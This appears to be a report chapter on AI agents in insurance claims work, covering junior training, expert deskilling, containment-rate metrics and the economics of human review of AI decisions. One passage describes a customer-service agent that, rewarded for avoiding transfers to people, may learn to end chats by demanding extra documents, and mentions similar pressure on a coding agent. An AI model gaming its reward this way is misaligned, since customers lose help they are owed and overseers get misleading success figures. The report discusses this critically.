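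The trials described above can't show how this affects her judgment, because the people they measured were probably still fairly fresh. Everett and colleagues' clinicians worked for an hour, Wu and colleagues' physicians handled six cases, and Chanda and colleagues' physicians answered 16 questions. The insurer can find out more by having experienced colleagues re-decide a random sample of claims from the first and last hours of the shift, without seeing the original decisions. If the decisions from the last hour are clearly worse, it is a mistake to count that hour as productive.

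Constantly seeing suspicious claims may also change what a handler considers normal, so that she begins to see fraud in honest ones. Mixing in ordinary work could help with both problems. The audits of settled claims provide some, and the insurer could also give handlers a few quick claims that its agents are able to settle. Giving each of the 134 handlers five 4-minute claims a day would add about 45 hours of work a day, enough to require eight more people. Nobody has shown that this is worth the money, but an insurer could cheaply try it with half of its staff and compare their errors with those of the other half.

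## Training people when AI does the beginners' work

A claims handler who can spot a staged burglary usually learned the trade on honest claims. After handling hundreds of ordinary claims, she notices when something is missing from a file. The insurer's AI agents now settle those ordinary claims.

Suppose beginners used to handle the 96,000 easier claims at five minutes each. That work occupied about 1,334 people, so an insurer that needed 15 new experts a year could promote the best one in 89. Now that AI handles those claims, the insurer has no beginners to choose from and must hire people specifically to train them as experts.

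AI can shrink the supply of experts in several ways. Firms may hire fewer juniors, the juniors they do hire may get less practice, and experts may lose skills they already have. An insurer could have one of these problems without the others, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Fewer junior posts

The best evidence on hiring comes from the records of ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used these records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. After allowing for shocks that affected whole firms, they found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations held steady or grew.

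Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and switched to a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and risen by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% a year earlier by the same measure. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than losing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, as one would expect if AI is taking over beginners' work.

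Several other explanations are possible. Interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is still about 18 percentage points after allowing for them. Allowing for remote work reduces it to between 15 and 17 points, depending on the measure. Education matters more. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap is only 9 points and barely statistically significant. The pandemic may have disrupted graduates' education, or AI may be best at what people learn in college, in which case this comparison hides part of AI's effect.

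The exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, and 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

A large national survey shows a gap of about 2 points for 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources show similar gaps, of 21 and 23 points. An insurer therefore has reason to take the decline seriously, even though Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

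### Less practice for the juniors who remain

A junior who keeps her job may still learn less if AI does the difficult part of each task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar set of programming tools. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

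InfoQ (2026) reports that the programmers who used AI scored 50% on average, while those who worked without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying because people need that skill to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

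Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. In three of them, people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, and average scores were between 65% and 86%, compared with 24% to 39% in the other three. But the patterns averaged only about four people each, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious programmers may have been the ones who asked more questions.

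AI help may also make people give up sooner. In an experiment with 168 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that those who had used AI on reading problems solved 76% of later ones without it, while people who had never had AI solved 89%. The AI users also skipped more problems. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for help with logic puzzles more often when help cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. People who struggle may be more likely to ask, so that result is weaker evidence of harm.

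These experiments were much shorter than a career. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite international contests, probably because these contests test people without AI and so exclude those who relied on it to do their practice. An insurer could copy this by testing trainees without AI before promoting them.

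Without such a test, the insurer may not notice a problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use show how people apply the skills they have, but not whether they are gaining new ones. It doesn't conclude that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, because the controlled studies are too small to show that. The insurer's records might likewise show that a trainee settles 25 claims a day with an agent's recommendations, but not how many she could settle alone.

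### Fading skill among experts

Evidence on experts comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The study compared examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before their centers introduced it with those they did without AI in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

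A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but nobody assigned the examinations at random. The patients may have changed between the two periods, or the season may have made a difference.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that looked for a lasting effect of using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which a growth of at least 5 millimeters was found.

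| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found that neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. Their trial also doesn't rule out a lasting loss, because the plausible range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

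The insurer's handlers are more like the Polish doctors, because they keep working with AI every day. Unlike the doctors, who still examined every patient, they do fewer routine cases. The colonoscopy evidence gives some support to Bainbridge's warning about operators losing their skills, but it can't show how quickly claims handlers would lose theirs.

### Why a single firm trains too few people

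The economist Gary Becker explained why firms hesitate to teach skills that are useful elsewhere. If one insurer spends three years training a handler, a rival that spent nothing on training can offer her higher pay. Routine work used to reduce this problem, because juniors earned money for the firm while they learned. Garicano argues in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that AI removes this income. His example is a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. Those fees pay for her training as well as her salary.

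Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when such arrangements survive. This depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, the firm has less knowledge to sell to its trainees, and training gets shorter and may stop.

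A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. A trainee has no savings, so she pays for her training by working for nothing. She can leave at any time and earn whatever her current knowledge is worth. If the firm teaches her everything in the first month, she will leave in the second, so it has to release its knowledge gradually. Suppose a fully trained person produces X a year and everyone discounts the future at a rate r. A trainee with t years left will stay only if her current output is no more than

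X × e^(−rt).

If training lasts T years, the work the firm gets from her is worth, in today's money,

T × X × e^(−rT).

Longer training gives the firm more years of the novice's work, but she has to start at a lower level. The best length is 1/r years, with the novice producing X/e at the start. AI doesn't change this if she can outperform it at that level. If she can't, her work is worth nothing until she catches up, so the firm has to teach her enough at the start to match AI and has less knowledge left to trade for her labor. The table uses an invented discount rate of 25% a year.

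| Expertise leverage ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain compared with the best case |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 4 years | 100% |
| 2 | 2.8 years | 94% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 years | 73% |
| 1.2 | 9 months | 41% |

In this version, the firm's gain falls only slightly when the ratio drops just below e. Even at a ratio of 2, the firm loses only 6% of its gain, and it would more than recover that if AI also made fully trained people 7% more productive. At lower ratios, the gain may no longer cover the cost of hiring and supervising a trainee.

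The insurer could roughly estimate the ratio by comparing how many escalated claims trainees and fully trained handlers settle. If a trainee who has just become more useful than the agents settles 12 a day and a fully trained handler settles 30, the ratio is 2.5 and training is still worthwhile. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes this as a race between the floor, which AI raises by doing simple work, and the ceiling, which it raises by making experts more productive.

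Garicano and Rayo consider one senior and one junior, who will agree on training whenever it benefits them both. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, think the problem is wider. In their model, people learn by doing tasks, and what they learn is useful throughout an industry. Firms automate too much because they ignore the learning that their competitors' future managers lose. A single worker can't prevent this by accepting lower pay, because her pay cut would be too small to change what the firm automates.

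They also describe the related model in Ide (2025), *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, in which novices can't borrow or accept pay below a certain floor, so some training that would be worth its cost never happens.

These models imply different policies. If Garicano and Rayo are right, an insurer that stops training juniors may be doing so only because training no longer pays. If Afrouzi and colleagues are right, it may be helping to create a shortage of trained people that will hurt every insurer. Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidize the creation of new ones. They don't recommend taxing AI in general, because in their model it also helps managers create new tasks from which juniors can learn.

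### How many trainees the insurer needs

In the invented example, the insurer needs 150 people for escalated claims and audits. If 10% leave each year, it needs 15 replacements, and if half of all trainees drop out, 30 must start each year. These figures assume that the 150 are the whole staff. If the insurer employs 249 people so that it can handle claims every day of the year, it needs about 25 replacements and 50 new trainees annually.

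More people are in training at any time than start each year. If training takes three years and people drop out steadily, about 68 trainees will work alongside the 150 handlers. Assuming an invented figure of £30,000 a year for each trainee, they cost about £2 million a year, or £135,000 for each one who qualifies. If each trainee also needs an hour of a handler's time a day, the insurer needs another 12 handlers to cover the lost time.

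Reducing the dropout rate is one of the best ways to save money. If only a quarter dropped out, the insurer could start 20 trainees a year instead of 30, and would have about 53 in training at a time. It might lower the dropout rate by testing applicants on a few old claims before hiring them.

### Comparing the remedies

Paid training posts bring in new people, but the insurer also has to give them suitable cases to learn from and keep its experts in practice. The costs below are rough figures for the invented example.

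| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Paid training posts | £2 million a year and 12 handlers' time | Replace lost junior posts, but don't guarantee learning |
| Simulated claims | 2 handlers' time to prepare files | Indirect, from experiments on unaided practice |
| Reserved routine claims | 3 handlers' time | Indirect, from the same experiments |
| Shadowing | Part of the daily hour of supervision | Weak if trainees only watch |
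| Unaided practice for experts | 4 handlers' time | Mixed, from colonoscopy |

A simulator for claims handlers could be as simple as a collection of old files. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that historians train on decisions made centuries ago. They reconstruct what someone knew at the time, try to resist hindsight, and compare cases. A trainee could likewise decide an old burst-pipe claim from the papers available when it was first decided, then see what happened on appeal. The insurer can choose rare and difficult claims, and no claimant suffers if the trainee gets one wrong. But the trainee can't ask the claimant questions, and the original decision may have been wrong.

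Reserved routine claims are real claims that trainees decide without seeing the agent's answer. If each of the 68 trainees decides 20 a day, that uses 1,360 of the 96,000 claims the agents would otherwise settle alone. This needn't lower quality, because the agents can decide the same claims in the background and a senior handler can settle any disagreement. If trainees get 10% wrong and agents 3.1%, there will be about 170 disagreements a day, which take 17 hours to settle at six minutes each. If trainees and agents make unrelated mistakes and the senior handler is always right, about four of the 1,360 claims end up wrong, compared with 42 when the agents work alone.

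Juniors won't learn everything from easy claims, though. *The Capability Transfer* proposes having them work alone on some of the tasks that AI can't do, even though quality will suffer for a while. The insurer should do this late in training, starting with hard claims where a mistake would be easy to correct.

Shadowing, in which a trainee watches an experienced handler work, adds little work because the handler has to decide the claim anyway. But the trainee sees the answer without having to find it, much like the programmers who let AI write their code. She will probably learn more if she writes down her own decision before the handler explains hers.

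Airline pilots stay in practice by rehearsing emergencies in simulators, even though automation does much of the routine flying. The insurer's handlers could similarly spend half a day each month deciding ordinary claims without the agents' summaries or recommendations. This would take up the working time of about four people. The Norwegian results suggest that unaided skill may survive a period of working with AI, but they don't show whether half a day a month would be enough to maintain it.

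There are several ways to pay for this training. Garicano writes that Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment. A refund that large would cut the insurer's £2 million bill to £200,000, but taxpayers would pay the rest. Insurers could instead share the cost of a joint training program, and it would then matter less which of them the graduates worked for. Kellogg Insight describes a third option, in which trainees agree to work for lower pay for a period after they qualify. That protects the insurer's investment but passes the cost to the trainees, who can least afford it.

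### If better AI arrives before the shortage

AI could also help people learn faster. *The Capability Transfer* describes an AI tutor that withheld solutions and required students to do their own working. Their performance more than doubled while they had the tutor, and they did no worse without it. This is much better than what Shen and Tamkin found with an assistant that gave full answers, but it isn't evidence that the students became better at working unaided. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also showed no clear lasting gain. If a good tutor cut training from three years to 18 months, the insurer would have about 34 trainees at a time instead of 68 and could save £1 million a year.

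A stronger objection to training is that better agents may leave experts little to do. If the insurer needs 10% fewer handlers each year, departures alone will shrink the staff fast enough, and it needs no trainees. If it needs only 5% fewer each year, it will have to replace about eight handlers in the first year, so it should start about 15 trainees.

The insurer has to choose before it knows which of these will happen. Suppose it stops training for three years and then discovers it still needs 150 handlers. By then it has 109. New trainees take another three years to qualify, and only 80 of the original staff remain when they do. The missing 70 could have decided about 2,100 escalated claims a day. The insurer could try to hire handlers from its rivals, but the rivals may have stopped training too.

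Training at the full rate for those three years would have cost about £6 million, plus the handlers' time. If the agents improved quickly, most of that money would be wasted, and some trainees would have spent years preparing for jobs that no longer existed. A sensible compromise is to start about 15 trainees a year, tell them that the work may disappear, and adjust the number each year. The insurer should base the number on the hours spent on escalated claims and audits rather than on the escalation rate, which could also fall because the agents are missing more exceptions.

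## Targets that keep cases away from people

An escalation rate can also fall because managers have made it a target. In customer service, managers often target the opposite figure, the *containment rate*, which is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a person. This rate is easy to measure because the software only has to record whether a member of staff joined the chat, but a customer who closes the window in anger counts the same as one who got what she wanted.

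### Three ways to score the same day

Suppose that the insurer also has an AI agent that answers 10,000 chats a day, about things like late payments and missing letters. People take over 2,000 of them. The other 8,000 end without a person, so containment is 8,000 ÷ 10,000, or 80%. These invented figures show what happened in the 8,000:

| Outcome | Chats |
|---|---|
| The agent solved the problem | 5,500 |
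| The customer gave up | 1,500 |
| The customer got a wrong answer and didn't notice | 600 |
| The customer came back with the same problem | 400 |

*Resolution* is the share of all chats in which the agent solved the problem, which is 5,500 ÷ 10,000, or 55%.

*Deflection* is the percentage drop in contacts that staff answer, compared with an estimate of how many they would have answered without the agent. If the insurer's staff used to answer 6,000 contacts a day and now answer 2,000, deflection is 4,000 ÷ 6,000, or 67%. This is lower than containment because a chat window attracts questions that nobody would have phoned about. Like containment, deflection has the flaw of counting customers who gave up.

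A supplier could describe this agent as 80%, 67% or 55% successful. The terms also overlap in practice. In a 2024 help page, Zendesk, which sells customer service software, tells firms to use their count of automated resolutions to see how well their bot is "deflecting" requests.

### What suppliers charge for

Many suppliers now charge for each resolved case, so the definition of "resolved" determines the bill. Intercom charges $0.99 for each successful outcome from its AI agent, Fin. A chat counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours of it. According to Intercom's pricing page, this includes chats that a frustrated customer leaves. Intercom doesn't charge if the customer never replies to a question from Fin, and it removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help.

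Asking for a person normally cancels the charge too, but a firm can have Fin collect information before it hands over a chat. If the customer asks for a person and then doesn't supply the information, Intercom counts the chat as resolved and charges for it, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Stripe, which processes Intercom's billing, describes a much stricter rule in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, under which Intercom charges only when the customer confirms that the answer worked. A buyer should rely on the supplier's own definition.

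Zendesk waits 72 hours for the customer to follow up, then has a language model read the conversation. If the model judges that the agent solved the problem, Zendesk counts the chat as a "verified resolution" and charges for it. Otherwise the chat is a "contained resolution", which is free. This is a better deal for the buyer, but the model judges only the text, so a wrong but convincing answer can pass. Zendesk also runs the model and loses money whenever a chat fails.

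Until May 2026, Zendesk's automated resolution rate included only verified resolutions. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the rate now includes contained ones as well:

old rate = verified ÷ all conversations

new rate = (verified + contained) ÷ all conversations

The next table applies these definitions to the insurer's 10,000 chats. It assumes that Zendesk's model passes the 600 unnoticed wrong answers and fails the 1,500 chats where the customer gave up. It also assumes that neither supplier counts the 400 customers who came back.

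| Measure | Chats counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 8,000 | 80% |
| Fin's resolutions | 7,600 | 76% |
| Zendesk's new rate | 7,600 | 76% |
| Zendesk's old rate, and what it charges for | 6,100 | 61% |
| Problems actually solved | 5,500 | 55% |

The new formula would raise the insurer's rate by 15 percentage points even though no more problems were solved. Zendesk warned its customers to expect an increase. It also applied the new definitions to up to two years of past conversations, so the dashboard shows no sudden jump. But a manager who compares the dashboard with an old printed report will see an improvement that did not happen.

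Intercom would charge $7,524 for 7,600 chats at $0.99 each, or $1.37 for each problem that Fin solved. If a chat with a person costs the insurer $5, then each time a customer gives up, Intercom earns $0.99 and the insurer saves $4.01, so both companies gain at the customer's expense. Under Zendesk's stricter definition, the supplier earns nothing from that customer, but the insurer saves the whole $5, so it still gains when customers give up.

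Intercom also charges for some handovers. If a firm writes a procedure in which Fin collects photographs of a flooded cellar and then passes the case to a person, Intercom earns the usual $0.99. It therefore has no financial reason to avoid that handover, but it still earns nothing when a customer asks for a person.

### Ways to suppress escalation

A firm can keep customers away from its staff without refusing anyone. It can put the telephone number several menus deep, or let the AI agent answer each request for a person with another help article. If a fifth of customers leave each time they get an article instead of a person, almost half will have left after three requests, and each departure raises containment.

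Bonuses can have the same effect inside the firm. Suppose a manager at the insurer earns a bonus for cutting the escalation rate on claims from 4% to 3%. She can do this in an afternoon by lowering the agents' confidence threshold, and the insurer then needs 34 fewer people. The agents now decide 1,000 more claims a day themselves. If they get 30% of those wrong, the insurer makes 300 more wrong decisions a day, but the manager's bonus depends only on the escalation rate.

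A supplier paid per resolved case has a reason to make its agent persistent, and training can make it more persistent than the supplier intends. If a developer rewards an agent for every chat that ends without a transfer to a person, the agent also gets the reward when a customer gives up. It may learn to end chats by asking for one more document. Trębacz and colleagues described similar pressure on OpenAI's coding agent. Instructing an agent to avoid transfers can produce similar behavior without any training.

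### Evidence from banks and their customers

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, found in its 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* that bank chatbots could answer basic questions but became less effective as problems grew more complex. Some customers got stuck in repetitive loops with no way to reach a person. Many banks were still moving from programs with fixed rules to language models at the time. About 98 million people, 37% of the US population, had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, according to Katten's *Is Your AI Intelligent Enough?*.

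The CFPB also warned that a chatbot may not recognize when a customer is invoking a legal right. For example, a customer might write that she never made a payment, and the chatbot might respond by explaining how to read her statement. This is a missed exception, but if she gives up, the bank counts the chat as contained.

Today's models would understand her message much better. They don't help a customer who needs a decision only staff can make but can't find them, so that part of the report is less outdated.

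More recent evidence on failed handovers comes mainly from surveys and anecdotes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of a customer service bill, cites a poll in which 70% of Americans found automated phone systems frustrating. It also cites a 2024 survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. According to GovTech, the bill's author, Assemblymember Zbur, told a reporter that he had spent hours on the phone with a pharmacy over a basic prescription.

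None of this measures how often handovers fail, though an older figure comes closer. Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023) reports a claim by UJET that 78% of consumers end up turning to human support after automated service fails them. But UJET sells contact center software, and the figure doesn't show how many of those people got through. Firms could publish the actual rate of failed handovers from their own chat records, and buyers should ask suppliers for it.

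### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, published unusually detailed results when it introduced an AI assistant in 2024. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reports that in its first month the assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11 and were about as satisfied as with human staff. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

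The fall in repeat inquiries is the best evidence here that the assistant solved problems, although customers who give up also stop asking. The two-thirds figure shows only who handled the chats. The comparison of times may be unfair because the assistant probably got the easier questions, and chats are also short when customers give up.

The figure of 700 agents is hard to reconcile with the other figures. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 420,000 hours, but 700 full-time agents working 150 hours a month provide only 105,000 hours. The figures would be consistent if each agent handled four chats at once, or if much of the 11 minutes was waiting.

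Klarna paused hiring as it moved to AI. Fortune (2024) reported that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had an AI-generated version of himself present the company's results to show that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. In 2025, the company started bringing people back into customer service. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a plan to offer human help as a VIP service. Klarna would recruit some of its customers as staff, who would log in when demand rises.

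Klarna kept using the assistant after it returned to hiring. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). A Forrester analyst told the same outlet that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. That seems fair, since the company kept automating easy questions but decided it still needed people for others. Klarna's figures don't show how many customers gave up before it changed course.

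### The case for containment

Some customers like chatbots, although a California Senate committee wrote that "everybody hates them". At the challenger bank Lunar, 80% of customer sessions end without involving a person, and 70% of those get the top satisfaction rating. The bank's technology chief says in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026) that this share is higher than when people answered everything. The comparison favors the AI, because people used to answer the hard questions too and the new figure leaves out sessions the AI couldn't finish. Still, a customer who wants to know at midnight whether a payment has arrived has little reason to want a person.

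The survey of 594 consumers also gives a reason to answer quickly. In it, 81% said they would wait at least a minute for a person, but only about 23% said they would wait more than five minutes.

Needless escalation also delays help for customers who need a person. In the staffing example, 85 people handle 400 escalated claims an hour, with an average wait of about one minute. If the AI agents escalate another 20 claims an hour that they could have settled, the average wait rises to about ten minutes. A family with a flooded house then waits behind people who wanted to change an address. The insurer should therefore contain every case that its agents can settle well, but a containment target also rewards containing cases that they can't.

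### Laws on reaching a person

California's AB 1609, which the governor signed in September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) explains that these businesses must let customers request a human agent during regular business hours, then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. The businesses must also disclose when a customer is talking to a chatbot that she could mistake for a person.

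PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives a maximum fine of $5,000 per violation, while GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) gives $10,000. The June version of the bill set $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones, which may explain the difference. That version also left enforcement to public prosecutors, so customers couldn't sue.

Business groups opposed the bill. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) argued that it would raise costs and might make service worse. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the time limits too rigid, but it was about an early draft that allowed only five minutes. At the insurer's normal staffing, about one customer in a thousand would wait more than 15 minutes, so the final limit is easy to meet on an ordinary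 day, though it is much harder to meet after a storm. The law also lets a firm avoid hiring by offering next-day appointments, which will lead some customers to give up.

An earlier California law, AB 578, enacted in October 2025, covers food delivery. Platforms may still use automated systems for complaints, but they must let the customer promptly reach a person if automation can't solve the problem, Restaurant Dive reports.

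Spain's rule is stricter about time. When a customer on the phone asks for a person, the company must provide one within three minutes in at least 95% of cases, according to Clifford Chance's *Customer service under consumer protection law* (2026). The rule, Law 10/2025, covers essential services such as water, energy and transport, along with large companies in other fields. It came into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to Letslaw's *Customer Service Act*. They can't use answering machines or similar systems as their only form of customer service. Garrigues' *The new customer service law reshapes consumer protection* explains that bots are legal, but customers must be able to ask for a person at any point.

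If all of the insurer's escalated claims were telephone calls and 85 people were on duty, about 14% of callers would wait more than three minutes. Three more people would bring this below 5%. The target still puts no limit on how long the remaining 5% wait. For insurers in Spain, the rules for financial services also take priority over the general law.

Spain's law goes further than California's in verifying companies' service measurements. It provides for accredited auditors to check them every year (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). That makes it harder for companies to meet a target by redefining it, although financial firms are exempt from some of the general law's provisions.

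Both countries' laws depend on the customer asking, so they don't help the 600 people in the insurer's example who got a wrong answer and didn't notice.

### Measures that are harder to game

The insurer can keep using containment to plan costs but shouldn't tie bonuses to it. Four other measures are more reliable together, because cheating on one usually makes another worse.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Easiest way to cheat | Where the cheating shows |
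|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat contacts | Share of contained chats followed by another contact about the same problem within 30 days | Make it harder to get in touch again | Abandoned chats |
| Abandoned chats | Share of all chats in which the customer leaves with the problem unsolved | Count silence as success | Audits |
| Time to a person | Minutes from the first request for a person until one answers | Discourage people from asking | Abandoned chats and repeat contacts |
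| Missed exceptions | Share of a random sample of contained chats that a person should have handled | Leave awkward chats out of the sample | Repeat contacts |

Repeat contacts should include telephone calls, letters and new chats, because Intercom removes a charge only when the customer returns to the same conversation. In the example, 400 of the 8,000 contained chats (5%) led to a repeat contact.

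Abandoned chats are the hardest to count, because satisfied customers also often leave without saying anything. The insurer can check its records to see whether the customer got what she asked for, such as a payment or a corrected address, and telephone a random sample of the rest. In the example, the count would be 1,500 chats, or 15%.

The insurer should measure the wait for a person from the customer's first request for one, even if the agent replies with a question. It should look at the slowest 5% of waits as well as the average, and report separately how many customers asked for a person and never reached one. Otherwise, a customer who gives up after 40 minutes is left out of the figures, which makes the average wait look shorter.

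Only an audit can find the wrong answers that customers didn't notice. Info-Tech Research Group's *Zendesk Bets on AI That Solves, Not Just Deflects* notes that most contact centers review only a small share of their conversations. A small share can be enough if the insurer picks the chats at random. A sample of 400 contained chats would include about 30 of these wrong answers, enough to estimate that 5% to 10% of contained chats have this problem.

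The insurer should also change how it pays its supplier. If it pays a flat fee for every chat, the supplier earns the same whether the agent answers or hands over, and no longer profits when a customer gives up. The insurer can then deduct money for missed exceptions that the audit finds, and a smaller amount for needless escalations, so that the supplier doesn't send everything to the insurer's staff.

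## Why firms cut back on checking AI work

The insurer may cut back on review even if it drops its containment target and pays its supplier a flat fee. Checking finished work costs money, and each check is worth less to the firm as the agents improve.

### The firm's rule

Let e be the share of claims the agents get wrong, d the share of those errors a reviewer catches, L the firm's own loss from an error and c the cost of a check. Ignoring false overrides, a check pays for itself when

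e × d × L > c.

In an invented example, an insurer pays $6 to have a person check a claim handled by AI agents. Reviewers catch 60% of errors, and an uncaught error costs the insurer $1,200 in complaints, corrections and lost customers. If the agents get 1% of claims wrong, a check saves an average of 1% × 60% × $1,200 = $7.20, so the insurer checks. If a better model halves the error rate, a check saves only $3.60 and the insurer stops checking. The break-even error rate is 0.83%.

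*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives a similar cut-off for people who use AI's answers in research. It assumes that a check finds every error, and it adds the option of ignoring the answer. Checking is the best choice only in a middle band of reliability. People do better to ignore answers below the band, which are wrong too often to be worth checking, and to trust answers above it. If checking takes too much effort, it is never the best choice.

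The insurer's $1,200 doesn't include what its errors cost other people. If the insurer rejects a valid claim, a family may have to borrow money to mend its roof. If an error costs society $3,600 in total, including the insurer's $1,200, a check at the 0.5% error rate is worth $10.80 to society.

| Agents' error rate | Value of a check to the insurer | Value to everyone | Result when a check costs $6 |
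|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7.20 | $21.60 | The insurer checks |
| 0.5% | $3.60 | $10.80 | It stops, and others lose more than it saves |
| 0.2% | $1.44 | $4.32 | It stops, and the cut is justified |

Cutting checks is justified when a check costs more than it saves everyone combined, which for this insurer means an error rate below 0.28%. Between 0.28% and 0.83%, the insurer gains from cutting checks only because other people bear some of the losses. If it had been checking all 96,000 settled claims at the 0.5% error rate, stopping would save it about $230,000 a day and cost other people about $690,000 a day.

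The average also combines errors that affect the insurer differently. An overpayment costs the insurer money, but a wrongful rejection saves it the payout unless the claimant appeals. An insurer that applied the rule to each type of error separately might keep checking payments and stop checking rejections. That pattern would strongly suggest that it was moving losses onto claimants.

Some cuts in checking are justified. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. The best policy left those cases to the AI and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

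### Why rare errors make checking expensive

The rule treats the cost of a check as fixed, but that cost can rise as the agents improve, because the firm has to give reviewers a reason to stay attentive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. They found that a firm may rationally delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

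Suppose a reviewer values the effort of reading a claim properly, rather than approving it unread, at $1, and the insurer pays her a bonus for every claim that turns out right. Reading affects her bonus only when the agent is wrong and she catches the error. If the agent gets 1% of claims wrong and she catches 60% of those errors, this happens on 0.6% of claims. The bonus must then be at least $1 ÷ 0.006, or about $167 a claim, to make reading worth her effort. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the minimum bonus rises to about $333.

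*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any scheme that bases pay only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep a reviewer attentive grows without limit as AI errors approach zero.

The paper's solution is to plant errors and pay the reviewer for catching them. If 5% of her claims contain a planted error, attention earns her the bonus on 3% of claims, so a bonus of about $33 is enough. The bonus averages $1 a claim however good the agents become. This works only if the reviewer can't tell claims with planted errors from ordinary ones. The proof also assumes that she cares only about pay and effort. Many reviewers take pride in their work, so a real insurer wouldn't need to pay $333 a claim, but it still can't rely on an ordinary accuracy bonus to keep them alert.

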